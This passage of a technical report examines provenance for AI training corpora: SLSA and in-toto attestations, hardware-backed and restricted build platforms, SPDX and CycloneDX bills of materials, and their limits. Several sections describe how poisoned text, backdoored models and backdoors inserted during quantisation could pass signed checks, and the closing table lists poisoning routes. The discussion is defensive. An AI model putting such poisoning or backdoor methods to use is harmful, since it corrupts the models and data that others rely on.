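| Build type | Corpus filter, version 1 | Points to a document that explains the parameters and how to start a run |
| External parameters | Input: extracted-text-2026-03; repository: corpus-tools; release: 2.3; language: English; minimum score: 0.6 | Records what the university's staff chose |
| Internal parameters | 200 machines | Records what the builder chose |
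| Resolved dependencies | Manifest of extracted text, SHA-256 71aa…; filter code, Git commit 3e8b…; quality classifier, SHA-256 b05d…; language detector, SHA-256 c7f1…; container image, SHA-256 e62a… | Identifies the exact inputs |
| Builder identity | Build service B, hardened mode | Names the system that the user has to trust |
| Run details | Run 4172, with start and finish times | Helps an investigator to find the logs |
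| By-products | List of rejected documents, SHA-256 58d0… | Keeps evidence that isn't part of the output |
| Signature | Made with build service B's key, in the envelope around the statement | Shows that B issued the statement |

The subject is a manifest because listing every filtered file would make the statement very long. A user checks the manifest against the digest 9c4f… and then checks the files against the manifest. The list of rejected documents is optional, but it would let an investigator check whether the filter dropped a particular page.

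Some inputs appear twice, by name and by digest. A staff member requested the input by the name "extracted-text-2026-03", which the university could later attach to different files. The digest 71aa… identifies the files that the builder read. Similarly, 3e8b… identifies the exact code that "release 2.3" referred to on the day of the run.

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, so the user has to check them. If an employee lowers the minimum score to 0.2, build service B will still sign an accurate statement, and a user who expects 0.6 must notice the difference and reject the file. SLSA recommends keeping such settings in a configuration file in the code repository, so that checking the commit also checks the settings. The drawback for a dataset is that readers must then find and open that file to learn the minimum score.

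### From one statement to the next

A training team that wants to check the filtered files would proceed as follows.

1. The team decides in advance which builders it trusts, with which keys and up to which level. It may trust a builder only to Level 2 even if the builder claims Level 3.
2. The team's program verifies the signature and confirms that the key belongs to build service B. SLSA tells users to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, so a valid signature from another service is not enough.
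3. The program compares the subject's digest with the digest of the manifest that the team downloaded.
4. The program compares the build type, code repository and external parameters with the values that the team expects. It should reject any parameter that it doesn't recognise.
5. The program takes the input digest, 71aa…, and looks for a statement that has it as a subject. That is the statement for text extraction, and the program repeats the checks on it.

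The same procedure traces the finished corpus back to the crawl archives, where the chain ends with whatever the crawl operator has attested.

Expected values can come from the publisher, the code repository or the first release that the user accepts. The last method triggers an alert whenever a later release differs. A pipeline whose settings change every month would set off many alerts, and users may learn to ignore them.

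Matching digests don't show that every required step took place. If somebody skipped the filter, the deduplication statement would list 71aa… as its input, and every digest would still match. The team therefore needs its own list of required steps. In-toto can express such a list, including the order of the steps and who may perform each one.

SLSA also doesn't define a combined level for a chain of steps. The final shards can have Level 3 provenance even if the extracted text has none, so a publisher that advertises a "Level 3 corpus" should state the level of each step. Checking the provenance of dependencies is optional, and most users will stop at some point in the chain. The quality classifier, for instance, has its own training data, which another model may have labelled. A verifier can save later users work by publishing a signed summary of its checks, which they can rely on if they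 trust that verifier.

### Systems that issue and check provenance

Two research prototypes show how a builder might collect this evidence without relying on the person who submits the job. One uses special hardware, and the other restricts what the person can run.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that is unrelated to Apache Atlas, an open-source data catalogue. The system is designed on the assumption that the cloud company running the pipeline, the site distributing the files and the producer may be dishonest. It therefore runs each step in a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation and signs a report of which code ran in it. The prototype uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine.

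Before a step begins, Atlas hashes the inputs, compares the hashes with known good values, and checks the machine's hardware report. When the step finishes, Atlas signs a record of the inputs, outputs and system with a key generated inside the protected environment. The record includes the hash of each input's own attestation, which creates a chain like the one described above. Atlas then enters the record in a transparency log adapted from Sigstore's. The records use C2PA's format instead of SLSA's.

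Spoczynski and colleagues attached the Atlas prototype to Kubeflow, a program for running machine-learning pipelines, and tested it by fine-tuning two models, BERT (an older language model) and the BGE reranker (which sorts search results by relevance). Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing manifests, and caching cut verification time by up to half.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary and promise fuller benchmarks. Both tests involved fine-tuning, although the design also covers data processing. A simple text filter does much less computation per gigabyte than fine-tuning does, so hashing could take a larger share of its time. Hardware attestation for graphics processors was also still difficult, which matters for filters that run large classifiers on them.

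*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform, developed at Ghent University, that avoids special hardware by limiting what users can do. Users supply a dataset, a model and some settings, but no code. The platform then runs a fixed TensorFlow workflow in a locked-down container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record of the step. It also produces a signed bill of materials in the CycloneDX format.

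The test computer had 32 gigabytes of memory and a consumer graphics card. Producing the documents took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. The overhead was about 3% for the shortest runs and under 0.2% for the longest. But the runs differed only in the number of passes through the data, not in how much data had to be hashed, so the timings don't show how the method would perform on a corpus of many terabytes.

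AIBoMGen covers only the training step, and linking the records of several steps remains future work. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that valid but poisoned data will pass, since the platform checks the dataset's structure, not its quality or intent. The restricted design might suit data processing better than research on training. A university could offer a short list of approved filters and let staff choose only the thresholds, whereas researchers who train models often need to write new code.

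Provenance has no effect unless someone rejects data that lacks it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that would check each artifact before it entered a training or deployment system. For a dataset, the evidence would include its digest, version and sampling rules, recorded in signed in-toto attestations. The gate would allow the artifact, block it, or quarantine it until a person had reviewed it.

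In one example, a team downloads a model with no known signer, in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the file then tries to contact an outside server when the team opens it in an isolated test environment, the gate can block it.

Tan and colleagues' four-page position paper has an evaluation plan but no results. They intend to test scenarios involving a compromised software package, malicious files from a model hub and backdoored models, but none that starts with poisoned training text. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's policies fires. This could overstate the gate's strength, because a policy can fire without stopping the attack. They also plan to count false alarms and exceptions, which would help show whether the gate is practical for a team to use.

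### Inputs that nobody declared

In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) built and tested a different gate, a program that decides whether a team may reuse signed test results after changing its pipeline. They tried nine faults and manipulations, such as editing a failed result or presenting evidence for an older dataset. A gate that checked only for signed passing results and the current policy stopped three. The full gate also checked who had signed, which inputs the evidence covered and whether it had expired, and it stopped eight. In the ninth case, a test depended on a file missing from the list of inputs. When that file changed, the listed digests still matched, so every version of the gate allowed the release.

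To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). DVC reads a file that lists each stage's command, inputs, settings and outputs. It reruns a stage only if something on the list has changed, and otherwise reuses the old output. They replayed 38,083 changes to the projects and automatically analyzed the code to find inputs missing from the lists.

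DVC's rule for reusing stages avoided 83.4% of stage runs. But in 3.3% of the changes, it reused at least one stage whose code or configuration had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Counting changes to the surrounding software, such as library versions, raised the share of changes to 13.2%. Among stages that ran a Python program, 54% had at least one local code file missing from their dependency list, and 6% didn't list the program itself.

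Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of the flagged cases by hand. They confirmed an undeclared input in 36, and in 14 of those the change had plausibly altered the output. In one, somebody had switched a text-cleaning step back on in an unlisted file. When they reran a sample of stages, they also found a project that kept its list of data columns in an undeclared settings file. A developer had added 13 columns, but DVC would have reused the old training table without them.

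These are public projects, many of them for courses or personal use, so companies may do better or worse. The analysis also misses some inputs, such as files whose names the program computes at run time, so the true rate of omissions in these projects could be higher.

Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies. A missing entry makes the signed statement incomplete. It can also make the output wrong if the builder reuses an old result instead of rerunning the stage, because that result may not reflect the current files. This would break SLSA's Level 3 rule that a build must give the same output with or without its cache, but the signed statement would not show the breach.

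Listing inputs automatically was the most effective remedy in the replay. Adding every local code file that a stage imports cut the rate of outdated reuse from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Rerunning a random tenth of the reused stages, and declaring each missing input that this exposed, reduced the number of affected changes by 22% at best, because developers added new files faster than this method could find the omissions.

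Programs that download inputs while running pose a related problem. A filter might fetch the latest list of blocked websites when it starts, so two runs of the same code could use different lists. Under SLSA, the builder should record such downloads, but again only as far as it can. It is safer to download the list in advance, record its digest and then run the filter without network access. In SLSA's terms, this is a hermetic build. Version 1.2 does not require hermetic builds, partly because both builders and individual builds would need substantial changes.

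### Steps that don't repeat exactly

SLSA doesn't require a second run to give the same output, and a statement about one run can be accurate even if nobody could reproduce it. Repeatability matters when an outsider wants to check the builder's work. In practice, data processing is less repeatable than Cesarano and Monperrus's description of it as deterministic might suggest.

Deduplication can produce different results from the same input. If two pages are nearly identical, the program may keep whichever it reads first, and that can vary between runs when 200 machines work in parallel. Sorting the documents beforehand solves this but takes extra time. A program that samples documents at random needs a fixed seed, the number that starts its random sequence, and the provenance should record it.

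Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun 40 of the stages their analysis had flagged. They ran each stage twice on the same version of the project and once on the changed version. Only three stages completed all three runs and produced matching output in the first two, while four gave different output from identical inputs. Most of the rest failed because of missing files, missing packages or other errors. Two tried to reach the network, even though the researchers had excluded code that appeared to use it. The sample was small and not limited to data preparation, but it suggests that a list of files and commands is often not enough to repeat a stage.

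*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies a similar problem with compressed models. Many people run a quantised model, a smaller version that stores each weight with fewer bits. The original developer may have signed the full model, but somebody else usually makes the compressed one and can sign that too. The second signature shows only who published the file. A dishonest publisher could insert a backdoor during compression, and the signature would still be valid.

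Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in the GGUF format. The full model and any calibration data were available for as many as 148 of them. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, so none met the researchers' standard for independent checking.

They then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four of the repositories. With only the information on the model's web page, they could reproduce one file exactly. Once they also knew the detailed compression recipe and a compiler setting for arithmetic, they could reproduce seven on one common type of processor. The setting controls whether the processor rounds after both a multiplication and the addition that follows, or only after the addition. This tiny difference can change the stored weights.

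A signature on a raw crawl does not cover a filtered version of it. Anyone who filters the crawl has to issue a new statement that links the output to the signed input, with enough detail for somebody else to repeat the work. Liu and Tsai note that SLSA's general fields could hold the missing facts about compression, but that a more specific profile would have to make them compulsory. A build type for corpus filtering could similarly require a record of seeds, library versions and processor settings.

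Accepting a rebuilt corpus that is only close to the original would be risky. In the model study, ordinary differences between computers would have let an attacker alter up to about 0.2% of the weights by one step each without standing out. For text, even a much smaller tolerance is too large. If a verifier accepted a difference of 0.01% in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, an attacker could hide 26 million tokens in it, about 60 times the combined length of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

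### Classifiers, language models and human labels

A small classifier is fairly easy to describe in a provenance statement because its weights are a file with a digest, but its decisions may vary between computers. A document could score 0.6000001 on one processor and 0.5999999 on another, and so pass a threshold of 0.6 only on the first. Liu and Tsai didn't test classifiers, but the rounding differences they describe could cause this. Rounding scores to three decimal places would make such cases rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

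Language models used as filters are harder to specify exactly, particularly when another company hosts them. The university might prompt a model to classify each page as educational or not, then keep the educational ones. It can record the prompt and the model's name, but it usually can't obtain a digest of the weights, and the company may update the model without changing its name. Many services also choose words partly at random, so repeating the same request can give a different answer.

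A practical solution is to split model-based filtering into two steps. One program sends the pages to the model and saves every answer in a file, and another selects pages according to the saved answers. The selection is then repeatable, and its provenance statement can include the file's digest. An outsider still can't confirm that the named model gave those answers, but can check that the selection matches them.

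Human labelling fits the Build track badly. Labellers often work on their own computers, and the same person may label the same item differently the second time. The Source track is a closer match because it covers changes that people make. Each label could be a change attached to an authenticated account, and a second trusted person could approve it, as Level 4 requires. The finished label file would enter the pipeline as an ordinary input with a digest.

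This would record who submitted a label and who approved it, but not whether the labeller had read the document or pasted it into a chatbot. The publisher should also record the labellers' instructions, because a change in them can alter thousands of labels even if everyone works carefully.

### If the builder is dishonest

All of the evidence so far depends on the builder being trustworthy. SLSA's definition of a builder includes the hardware, the software and the people who run the service. Level 3 protects against users of the service and against outsiders who try to interfere with a job, but it explicitly excludes malicious insiders at the service. An administrator with the signing key could add documents to the filtered files and issue a valid statement for the altered files.

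The strongest check is for a second organisation to run a step again and compare digests, which requires a repeatable step and access to the inputs. Liu and Tsai suggest that several rebuilders publish their results in a transparency log. For a corpus, the second organisation also needs enough storage for all the extracted text and permission to hold it.

Checking a random sample costs less. If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* items and a checker examines *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one is at least

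1 − e^(−*km*/*N*)

If the administrator adds 250 documents to a filtered set of one billion, examining a random sample of 12 million, or 1.2% of the set, gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one. For each sampled document, the builder would have to produce the extracted text it came from, with a Merkle proof that this text was in the signed input. The checker would then run the filter on that text. If the administrator added only one document, the checker would have to examine 950 million to have the same chance of catching it.

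This method works for a filter that evaluates each document separately, though the checker would also have to sample the input to detect documents the builder wrongly removed. The method works less well for deduplication, because whether a page should be kept depends on the other pages in the corpus.

Trusted hardware offers some protection when the data must stay private. With a system such as Atlas, an administrator should not be able to change the program or its memory unnoticed during a run. The user then relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the administrator, and Atlas does not cover physical attacks or side channels (leaks through signals such as timing). SLSA's draft Build Environment track would compare a build machine with known good values at startup. Hardware reports identify the program that ran, but somebody still has to read its code, because a filter written to let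 through every page with a certain phrase would also receive a valid report.

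## What does a bill of materials record about a dataset?

A bill of materials records a corpus's size, sources and licence in one document. Without one, a reader may have to piece these facts together from several provenance statements, because each statement describes one run of one program. A bill of materials can also record facts that no builder could observe, such as the university's intended use for the corpus.

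Most bills of materials use one of two formats. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit for software security. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), organisations often choose SPDX to track licences and provenance, and CycloneDX to manage vulnerabilities.

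### SPDX's Dataset profile

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, groups its fields into profiles for different subjects. The Dataset profile has 18 fields, and a producer must fill in six of them.

| Field | Required? | What the producer enters |
|---|---|---|
| datasetType | Yes | One or more kinds of data from a fixed list, such as text, image or video; the list includes "no assertion" |
| originatedBy | Yes | The person or organisation the dataset came from |
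| builtTime | Yes | When the producer made the dataset |
| releaseTime | Yes | When the producer released it |
| downloadLocation | Yes | An address for the dataset |
| primaryPurpose | Yes | The artifact's role, from a fixed list; for a dataset, normally "data" |
| dataCollectionProcess | No | Free text on how the producer gathered the data |
| dataPreprocessing | No | Free text on cleaning, filtering and similar steps |
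| datasetSize | No | The size in bytes |
| datasetNoise | No | Free text on errors and irrelevant material in the data |
| datasetUpdateMechanism | No | Free text on how the producer updates the dataset |
| datasetAvailability | No | How users get the data: direct download, query, registration, a click-through agreement, or a script that collects the content again |
| sensor | No | Instruments that collected the data, with their calibration |
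| knownBias | No | Free text on biases that the producer knows of |
| intendedUse | No | Free text on what the dataset is for |
| hasSensitivePersonalInformation | No | Yes, no or "no assertion" |
| anonymizationMethodUsed | No | Free text on how the producer disguised personal details |
| confidentialityLevel | No | One of four colours, from clear (anyone may have the data) to red (named recipients only) |

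The Linux Foundation's *The System Package Data Exchange (SPDX) Specification Version 3.0* (2024) makes the digest optional. It is one of the general fields that every kind of entry shares, and is not among the six required fields. A producer who includes a digest must give both its value and the hash function. If the university filled in only what the profile requires, the entry would amount to "text data from the university, made on 2 April, released on 20 April, available at this address". The entry would still be valid if somebody replaced every file at that address.

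Seven of the optional fields take free text. A program can store the text but can't easily compare it across datasets or check whether it is true.

### Why SPDX asks for so little

The working group that wrote the profile deliberately kept the list of required fields short. Rajbahadur belonged to the group, which the SPDX community set up in 2021. By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom had attended more than six. It considered 103 possible fields for datasets and models and kept 36. To be accepted, a field had to serve the purpose of the bill, there had to be a way to represent it, and members had to agree that it was necessary. The group then required only the fields that real projects were most likely to have and that regulators or auditors were likely to need.

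Early drafts of the standard were meant to record everything, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed records. Even the well-known image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have makers who haven't fully disclosed their sources. When Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, an engineer at a startup admitted that "we usually deprioritize documentation". A standard that required every dataset's full history would probably have had few users.

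Two of the compromises affect how thoroughly anyone can check an entry. The group created a single field for biases that the producer has documented, instead of listing every form of bias. An empty field could mean that the producer looked for bias and found none, or that nobody looked. The group also merged the history of the data and the history of the AI system into the free-text field for data collection, after discussions at a 2022 conference in Japan suggested that tracking them separately would discourage users. As a result, a producer may list a corpus's sources in a paragraph of prose.

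The group did replace free text with structured values in the fields for energy use and performance metrics, after someone at another conference asked how a program could search them. Both fields describe models, however, and the main descriptive fields for datasets remained free text.

Rajbahadur and colleagues report that the profiles could represent 13 of the 14 pieces of information required by the parts of the EU AI Act they studied, and all 46 requirements they drew from eight studies of industry needs. These results show that the profiles have a place to put the information, which a free-text field almost guarantees. In a trial at a large multinational software company, outside databases and web scraping could fill in 40% of the fields for models the company had obtained from others, so people would have had to find or write the rest.

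*Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (2025) is the guide for producers writing such entries. In late 2025 the group was preparing SPDX 3.1, with fields that would link a dataset to the prompts used to generate it. These fields would help with synthetic text, because "collection" poorly describes how it is produced.

### CycloneDX's data components

CycloneDX has had fields for datasets since version 1.5, released in 2023, and version 1.7 of October 2025 kept them. The format treats a dataset as a component, as it does a software library, and gives it the type "data". The component can have the usual fields for version, supplier, licence, digests and external links. Another field, pedigree, can list the components the dataset was made from.

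Inside the component, a data object holds the details specific to datasets:

- its type, which distinguishes a dataset from, for example, source code or a configuration file
- its contents, either included in the bill or given as an address
- a classification by sensitivity, and a description of any sensitive data
- a free-text description, and any charts that illustrate the data
- its governance, meaning the people or organisations that own the data, look after it and decide how others may use it

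CycloneDX requires even less than SPDX. The component needs only a type and a name, and the data object needs only a type. CycloneDX has no dedicated field for size, collection method or preprocessing, so a producer has to put these in the description or define custom properties. SPDX has no direct equivalent of CycloneDX's governance fields, which could help someone who finds a medical record in a corpus and needs to know whom to contact.

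A CycloneDX bill for a model can include a model card, a structured summary of how the model works and how well it performs. The card lists datasets, and each entry either describes a dataset directly or points to a data component elsewhere in the bill. If the university trained two models on the same corpus, both cards could point to one component, and a correction to that component would apply to both. SPDX links models to datasets through relationships called "trained on" and "tested on".

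CycloneDX puts training and evaluation data in one list, so a reader may have to check the description to tell them apart. This supports a criticism in *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, that CycloneDX does not express what part a dataset played in training or how it was split. *TAIBOM* makes a similar criticism of SPDX, describing it as treating datasets as ordinary files, but this overlooks the Dataset profile and the two relationships.

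### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It has seven groups of elements, one of which covers datasets, and it does not prescribe a file format. The dataset group has ten elements:

- name
- description, including whether the dataset was for pretraining, fine-tuning or evaluation
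- content and file format
- identifier, such as an address
- hash
- provenance, including the sources, creator, collection method, processing and labelling steps, and how the producer made any synthetic data
- statistical properties, such as the mean and variance
- sensitivity, including personal, copyrighted or national security data
- the software used to create and maintain the dataset, and any dataset it derives from
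- licence

The document describes the elements as "not mandatory" and says they create no requirements, standards or legislation, though some countries may require similar information under other laws. The French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), calls them "minimum requirements", which could mislead a reader who reads only the announcement.

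An AI system is also software, so its producer still needs an ordinary bill of materials. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, regards the AI elements as a supplement to the general ones, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In July, CISA and its partner agencies issued a new edition of the general list, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

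The G7 list includes a digest, which neither SPDX nor CycloneDX requires for a dataset. But its group on datasets lacks the separate elements for the hash function, the version and the date of the latest update that its group on models has. A 64-character digest could come from SHA-256 or SHA3-256, so a user might have to try both. The missing date matters more for a web corpus, because two crawls by the same organisation a year apart could have the same name, source and licence.

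Some elements fit text badly. The suggested statistics suit a table of numbers, but a text corpus has no mean or variance until someone decides what to measure, such as document length. The list also describes a hash of "the dataset file", but a large corpus usually consists of many files. The university could record the hash of its manifest instead.

### An entry for the filtered corpus

Suppose the university writes an entry for the output of its filtering step. The table gives invented values and shows where each would go in the two formats. The last column shows who could check each item.

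| Item | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the manifest: SHA-256 9c4f… | verifiedUsing | hashes | A program |
| Size: 150 terabytes | datasetSize | Custom property | A program |
| Identifier: an address on the university's download site | downloadLocation | Data contents, address | A program |
| Kind of data: text | datasetType; primaryPurpose is "data" | Component type "data"; data type "dataset" | A program |
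| Maker: the university | originatedBy | supplier | A program, if the university signed the bill |
| Dates: made 2 April 2026, released 20 April 2026 | builtTime, releaseTime | Custom properties | An auditor, in part |
| Source: text extracted from the March crawl, SHA-256 71aa… | "Descendant of" relationship | pedigree, ancestors | An auditor |
| Licence: an open database licence | "Has declared licence" relationship | licenses | An auditor |
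| Processing: English only, quality score of 0.6 or higher | dataPreprocessing | Description | An auditor |
| Personal information: yes | hasSensitivePersonalInformation | sensitiveData | An auditor, in part |
| Collection: public pages, skipping sites that refuse crawlers | dataCollectionProcess | Description | Nobody, from the entry alone |
| Known bias: the filter favours formal writing | knownBias | Description | Nobody, from the entry alone |
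| Intended use: pretraining | intendedUse | Description | Nobody, from the entry alone |

A program can check the first group quickly, but only the digest identifies the files. The size mainly helps a user notice an incomplete download, and an attacker can swap one document for another of the same length without changing the size. A program can confirm that an address works, but it would have to compare digests to know that the right files are there. It also has to know what the producer hashed, because a digest field can hold the digest of a manifest or of a single compressed archive. The university should state in the entry what it hashed.

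An auditor needs evidence from outside the bill. The SLSA provenance statement for the filtering step, which contains the digests 71aa… and 9c4f… and the minimum score, could serve as evidence for the source and the processing. Both formats allow links to outside documents, so the university can link to the statement. Without it, the auditor would have to obtain the extracted text and run the filter again. For the release date, an entry in a transparency log can show that the manifest existed by 20 April, but it can't rule out that someone received the corpus earlier.

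SPDX separates the declared licence, which the producer states, from the concluded licence, which the person writing the bill reaches after investigating. The two could easily differ for a web corpus. An open licence from the university that compiled the corpus may cover the compilation, but the people who wrote the pages normally keep the copyright in their text. An auditor can check the bill against the licence on a particular page, but not on every page.

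An auditor can confirm a "yes" answer about personal information by finding a single medical record, but would have to examine every document to confirm a "no".

Readers have to trust the university on the last three items, partly because of how it worded them. No one can test whether the filter "favours formal writing" until somebody defines formal writing. If the university had written that the filter kept 40% of news articles and 5% of forum posts, and had published the classifier that told them apart, an auditor with the data could have repeated the count. Similarly, the crawler's logs could support the claim that it skipped sites that refuse crawlers. But no data could verify the intended use, because it describes what the university had in mind.

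### Signed statements in TAIBOM

Anyone can write a bill of materials for somebody else's dataset, and SPDX and CycloneDX both allow unsigned bills. TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), a design from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, makes signing part of the format.

Each dataset has a record of its digest, source address, licence and time of last access. A second record groups the datasets used to train one model. A third links this group to the training code, settings and resulting weights, and a final link leads to the deployed system. Every record is signed and versioned, so a user can follow the links from a deployed chatbot back to its training data.

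Safronov and colleagues also want statements to travel along these links in the other direction. If a hospital found its patients' records in the university's corpus and signed a statement saying so, a program could follow the links forward from the corpus and flag every model trained on it. The same method would work for a security flaw in a training library, where it could use existing public lists of known flaws.

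They describe this mechanism only in outline, and its rules would need care because combining or filtering datasets affects some claims differently from others. If one of two datasets contains medical records, the combined dataset does too, unless the team has removed them. But the combined dataset is free of medical records only if both parts are. If a filter removes the affected pages, a warning automatically copied to the filtered corpus would be false. A practical system would probably have to treat an inherited statement as a reason to investigate, and let somebody sign a later statement that the problem no longer applies.

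Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards on four tasks and find it better at all of them. The comparison lists features but includes no measurements. It is also somewhat unfair to SPDX and CycloneDX, which can both hold a dataset's digest. AIBoMGen, the Ghent platform described earlier, already signs its CycloneDX bills. TAIBOM's real advantage is that it requires producers to include both the digest and the signature.

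The comparison also lists TAIBOM as able to detect data poisoning, but signed digests can reveal only changes made after signing. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because the design assumes that dataset providers and signers are trustworthy. They also leave for future work how to withdraw signatures when a dataset turns out to have been poisoned.

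For datasets of a petabyte or more, they suggest signing the hashes of only a sample of blocks to save time. This seems unwise because users need to know which blocks the signature covers, so an attacker can find out too and alter the others. The time saved is also modest, since 100 cores could hash a petabyte in under three hours at the speed assumed earlier, if the storage could supply data fast enough.

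### Apache Sourcelume

A bill of materials often comes with the product it describes, so people who don't have a dataset may have nowhere to look for its bill. Apache Sourcelume builds on existing standards for describing datasets, adding signatures and a registry where producers publish records that others can fetch by identifier. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) made it a top-level project in August 2026. Jamie Goodyear, the project's chair, describes a signed record as "accountability" and not as an endorsement.

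Sourcelume has two kinds of record. A provenance record describes a dataset's origin, its licence and the organisations that have held it. A training provenance record lists the datasets a model learned from, with each one's identifier, number of tokens and share of the total. Nierbeck and Goodyear added the second kind after a user asked whether a program could fetch a model's provenance (*Tiny model, full provenance*, 2026). SPDX and CycloneDX could already link a model to its datasets, so the main additions are a neutral place to publish the list and a way to state how complete it is.

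The producer of a model chooses one of three values for disclosure: complete, partial or undisclosed. This resolves an ambiguity in ordinary bills, where a short list of datasets could mean that the model had few sources or that the producer omitted most of them. Nierbeck and Goodyear argue that an honest refusal to disclose is also worth publishing. It at least lets buyers exclude such models or researchers count them.

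A program can check whether a record is consistent, for example by flagging one that declares complete disclosure but lists datasets that make up only 80% of the tokens. But a producer could hide a dataset by leaving it out and recalculating the shares to add up to 100%. "Complete" is therefore another claim that rests on the producer's word, although a signature makes it harder to deny later.

The project tried its dataset records on DFM Mímir, a public training corpus from the Danish Foundation Models project. Nierbeck and Goodyear checked the records dataset by dataset against the tables in the corpus's own report. Their check is evidence that the format can hold the details of a real corpus with many parts, but it doesn't test whether those details are true, because any error in the report would also appear in the records. Sourcelume is meant to put claims in a common form at a fixed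 address, where other people can compare and dispute them, and the project does not claim to settle whether they are true.

Nierbeck and Goodyear cite a 2024 audit that found licences missing for more than 70% of datasets on popular hosting sites. A registry could make missing licences easier to notice, but somebody would still have to track down each one.

### How much one entry should cover

None of these formats limits how much data one entry may cover. A producer could list only "Common Crawl" as the source of a corpus. Common Crawl is a non-profit that regularly publishes large crawls of the web, so the entry could refer to any of many collections, each with billions of pages.

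The bill's level of detail determines what a reader can do with it. Suppose a security researcher finds 250 poisoned pages on one website, and the university wants to know whether its corpus contains them.

| What the entry identifies | What the university could learn |
|---|---|
| "Common Crawl" | The pages could be in the corpus, as they could in almost any web corpus |
| One crawl, by name and date | Whether the crawler collected the pages, if the crawl has an index of addresses |
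| The manifest of the filtered files, by digest | Which files to search, and proof that they are the right ones |
| Every page in the filtered corpus, by address and digest | Whether the pages passed the filter |

The last level is too large for an ordinary bill of materials. At 500 bytes a page, a list of one billion pages would take up 500 gigabytes. Rajbahadur and colleagues thought a full bill for a self-driving car might reach a few gigabytes, and they considered even that impractical. Safronov and colleagues list the right level of detail as an open question.

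A list of websites might be a reasonable compromise. If the corpus draws on 20 million sites and each line takes 50 bytes, the list fills one gigabyte. The university could publish it as a separate file and include the file's digest in the bill. The list would show whether the corpus contains anything from the affected site, but not which pages.

The university could also keep a full index of pages and put only its Merkle root in the bill. This would keep the bill short, and if the tree were sorted, the university could prove whether a particular page was in the index. The university would need to plan for this before running the filter, because building the index afterwards would mean reading the whole corpus again.

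Large entries also make some of the other fields nearly useless. A corpus of a billion web pages almost certainly contains personal information, so the answer to SPDX's yes-or-no question is "yes" for every such corpus, and the field doesn't help users choose between them. One licence field can't describe pages with thousands of different terms. The university could split the corpus into parts, such as encyclopedia articles, government documents and everything else, and write an entry for each. The entries for the first two would be fairly precise, but the entry for the third, probably by far the largest, would still be vague.

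## Which poisoning attacks would these attestations stop?

Checking attestations can expose most changes that an attacker makes to the university's corpus after the crawl. It can't expose poison that was already in the pages when the crawler collected them, because a valid chain of attestations shows only that the data is unchanged and came by a stated route.

The table lists seven ways to get poisoned text into the corpus and the evidence that could reveal each one.

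| Attack | What would reveal it | What this assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file on a mirror site | The university's OMS signature over the manifest | Users know whose signature to expect and which release is current | Users accept a stranger's corpus or a withdrawn release |
| Someone alters a file in storage between two steps | In-toto statements whose output and input digests don't match | The first step hashed the file before the attacker reached it, and the next step checks it | The altered file's digest enters the record as genuine |
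| An attacker controls the machine that runs a step | A second machine's statement with a different output digest | The step is repeatable and the second machine is independent | The poisoned output has valid provenance |
| A thief signs with the university's login | An unexpected entry in the transparency log, or a release without provenance | The university watches the log, or users insist on provenance | The poisoned corpus looks official |
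| A dishonest employee signs a poisoned release | Statements from earlier steps that don't account for the added text | The employee doesn't control those steps as well | The employee can write a consistent false history |
| The publisher describes the data falsely | SLSA provenance that contradicts the bill of materials | The builder recorded the disputed fact | The false description has a valid signature |
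| An outsider poisons web pages before the crawl | Nothing, although a crawl attestation can identify the pages' source | Not applicable | Every check passes |

### Changes after the crawl

The OMS check catches a mirror site that replaces one of the 100,000 shards, but a mirror could still serve the university's withdrawn first release as the latest one. Nesbitt explains how The Update Framework (TUF), a system for securing software downloads, prevents this. The publisher regularly signs short-lived statements of which release is current. The user's program rejects any version older than the last one it recorded and checks whether the statement has expired. The key for these statements has to stay online, but someone who steals it can't use it to approve new files. The university would have to supplement OMS with a similar mechanism.

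Attackers can also alter files in storage. In 2021, intruders altered a script belonging to Codecov, a software-testing company, in the storage bucket that held it after the build. Nesbitt points out that an in-toto rule would have caught this by requiring the files that enter the distribution step to match those that leave the build. The university could apply the same rule between every two consecutive steps of its pipeline. Its filter should also hash each file while writing it. If the filter reads the files back an hour later to hash them, an attacker could change them in the meantime, and the signed statement would then contain the digests of the altered files.

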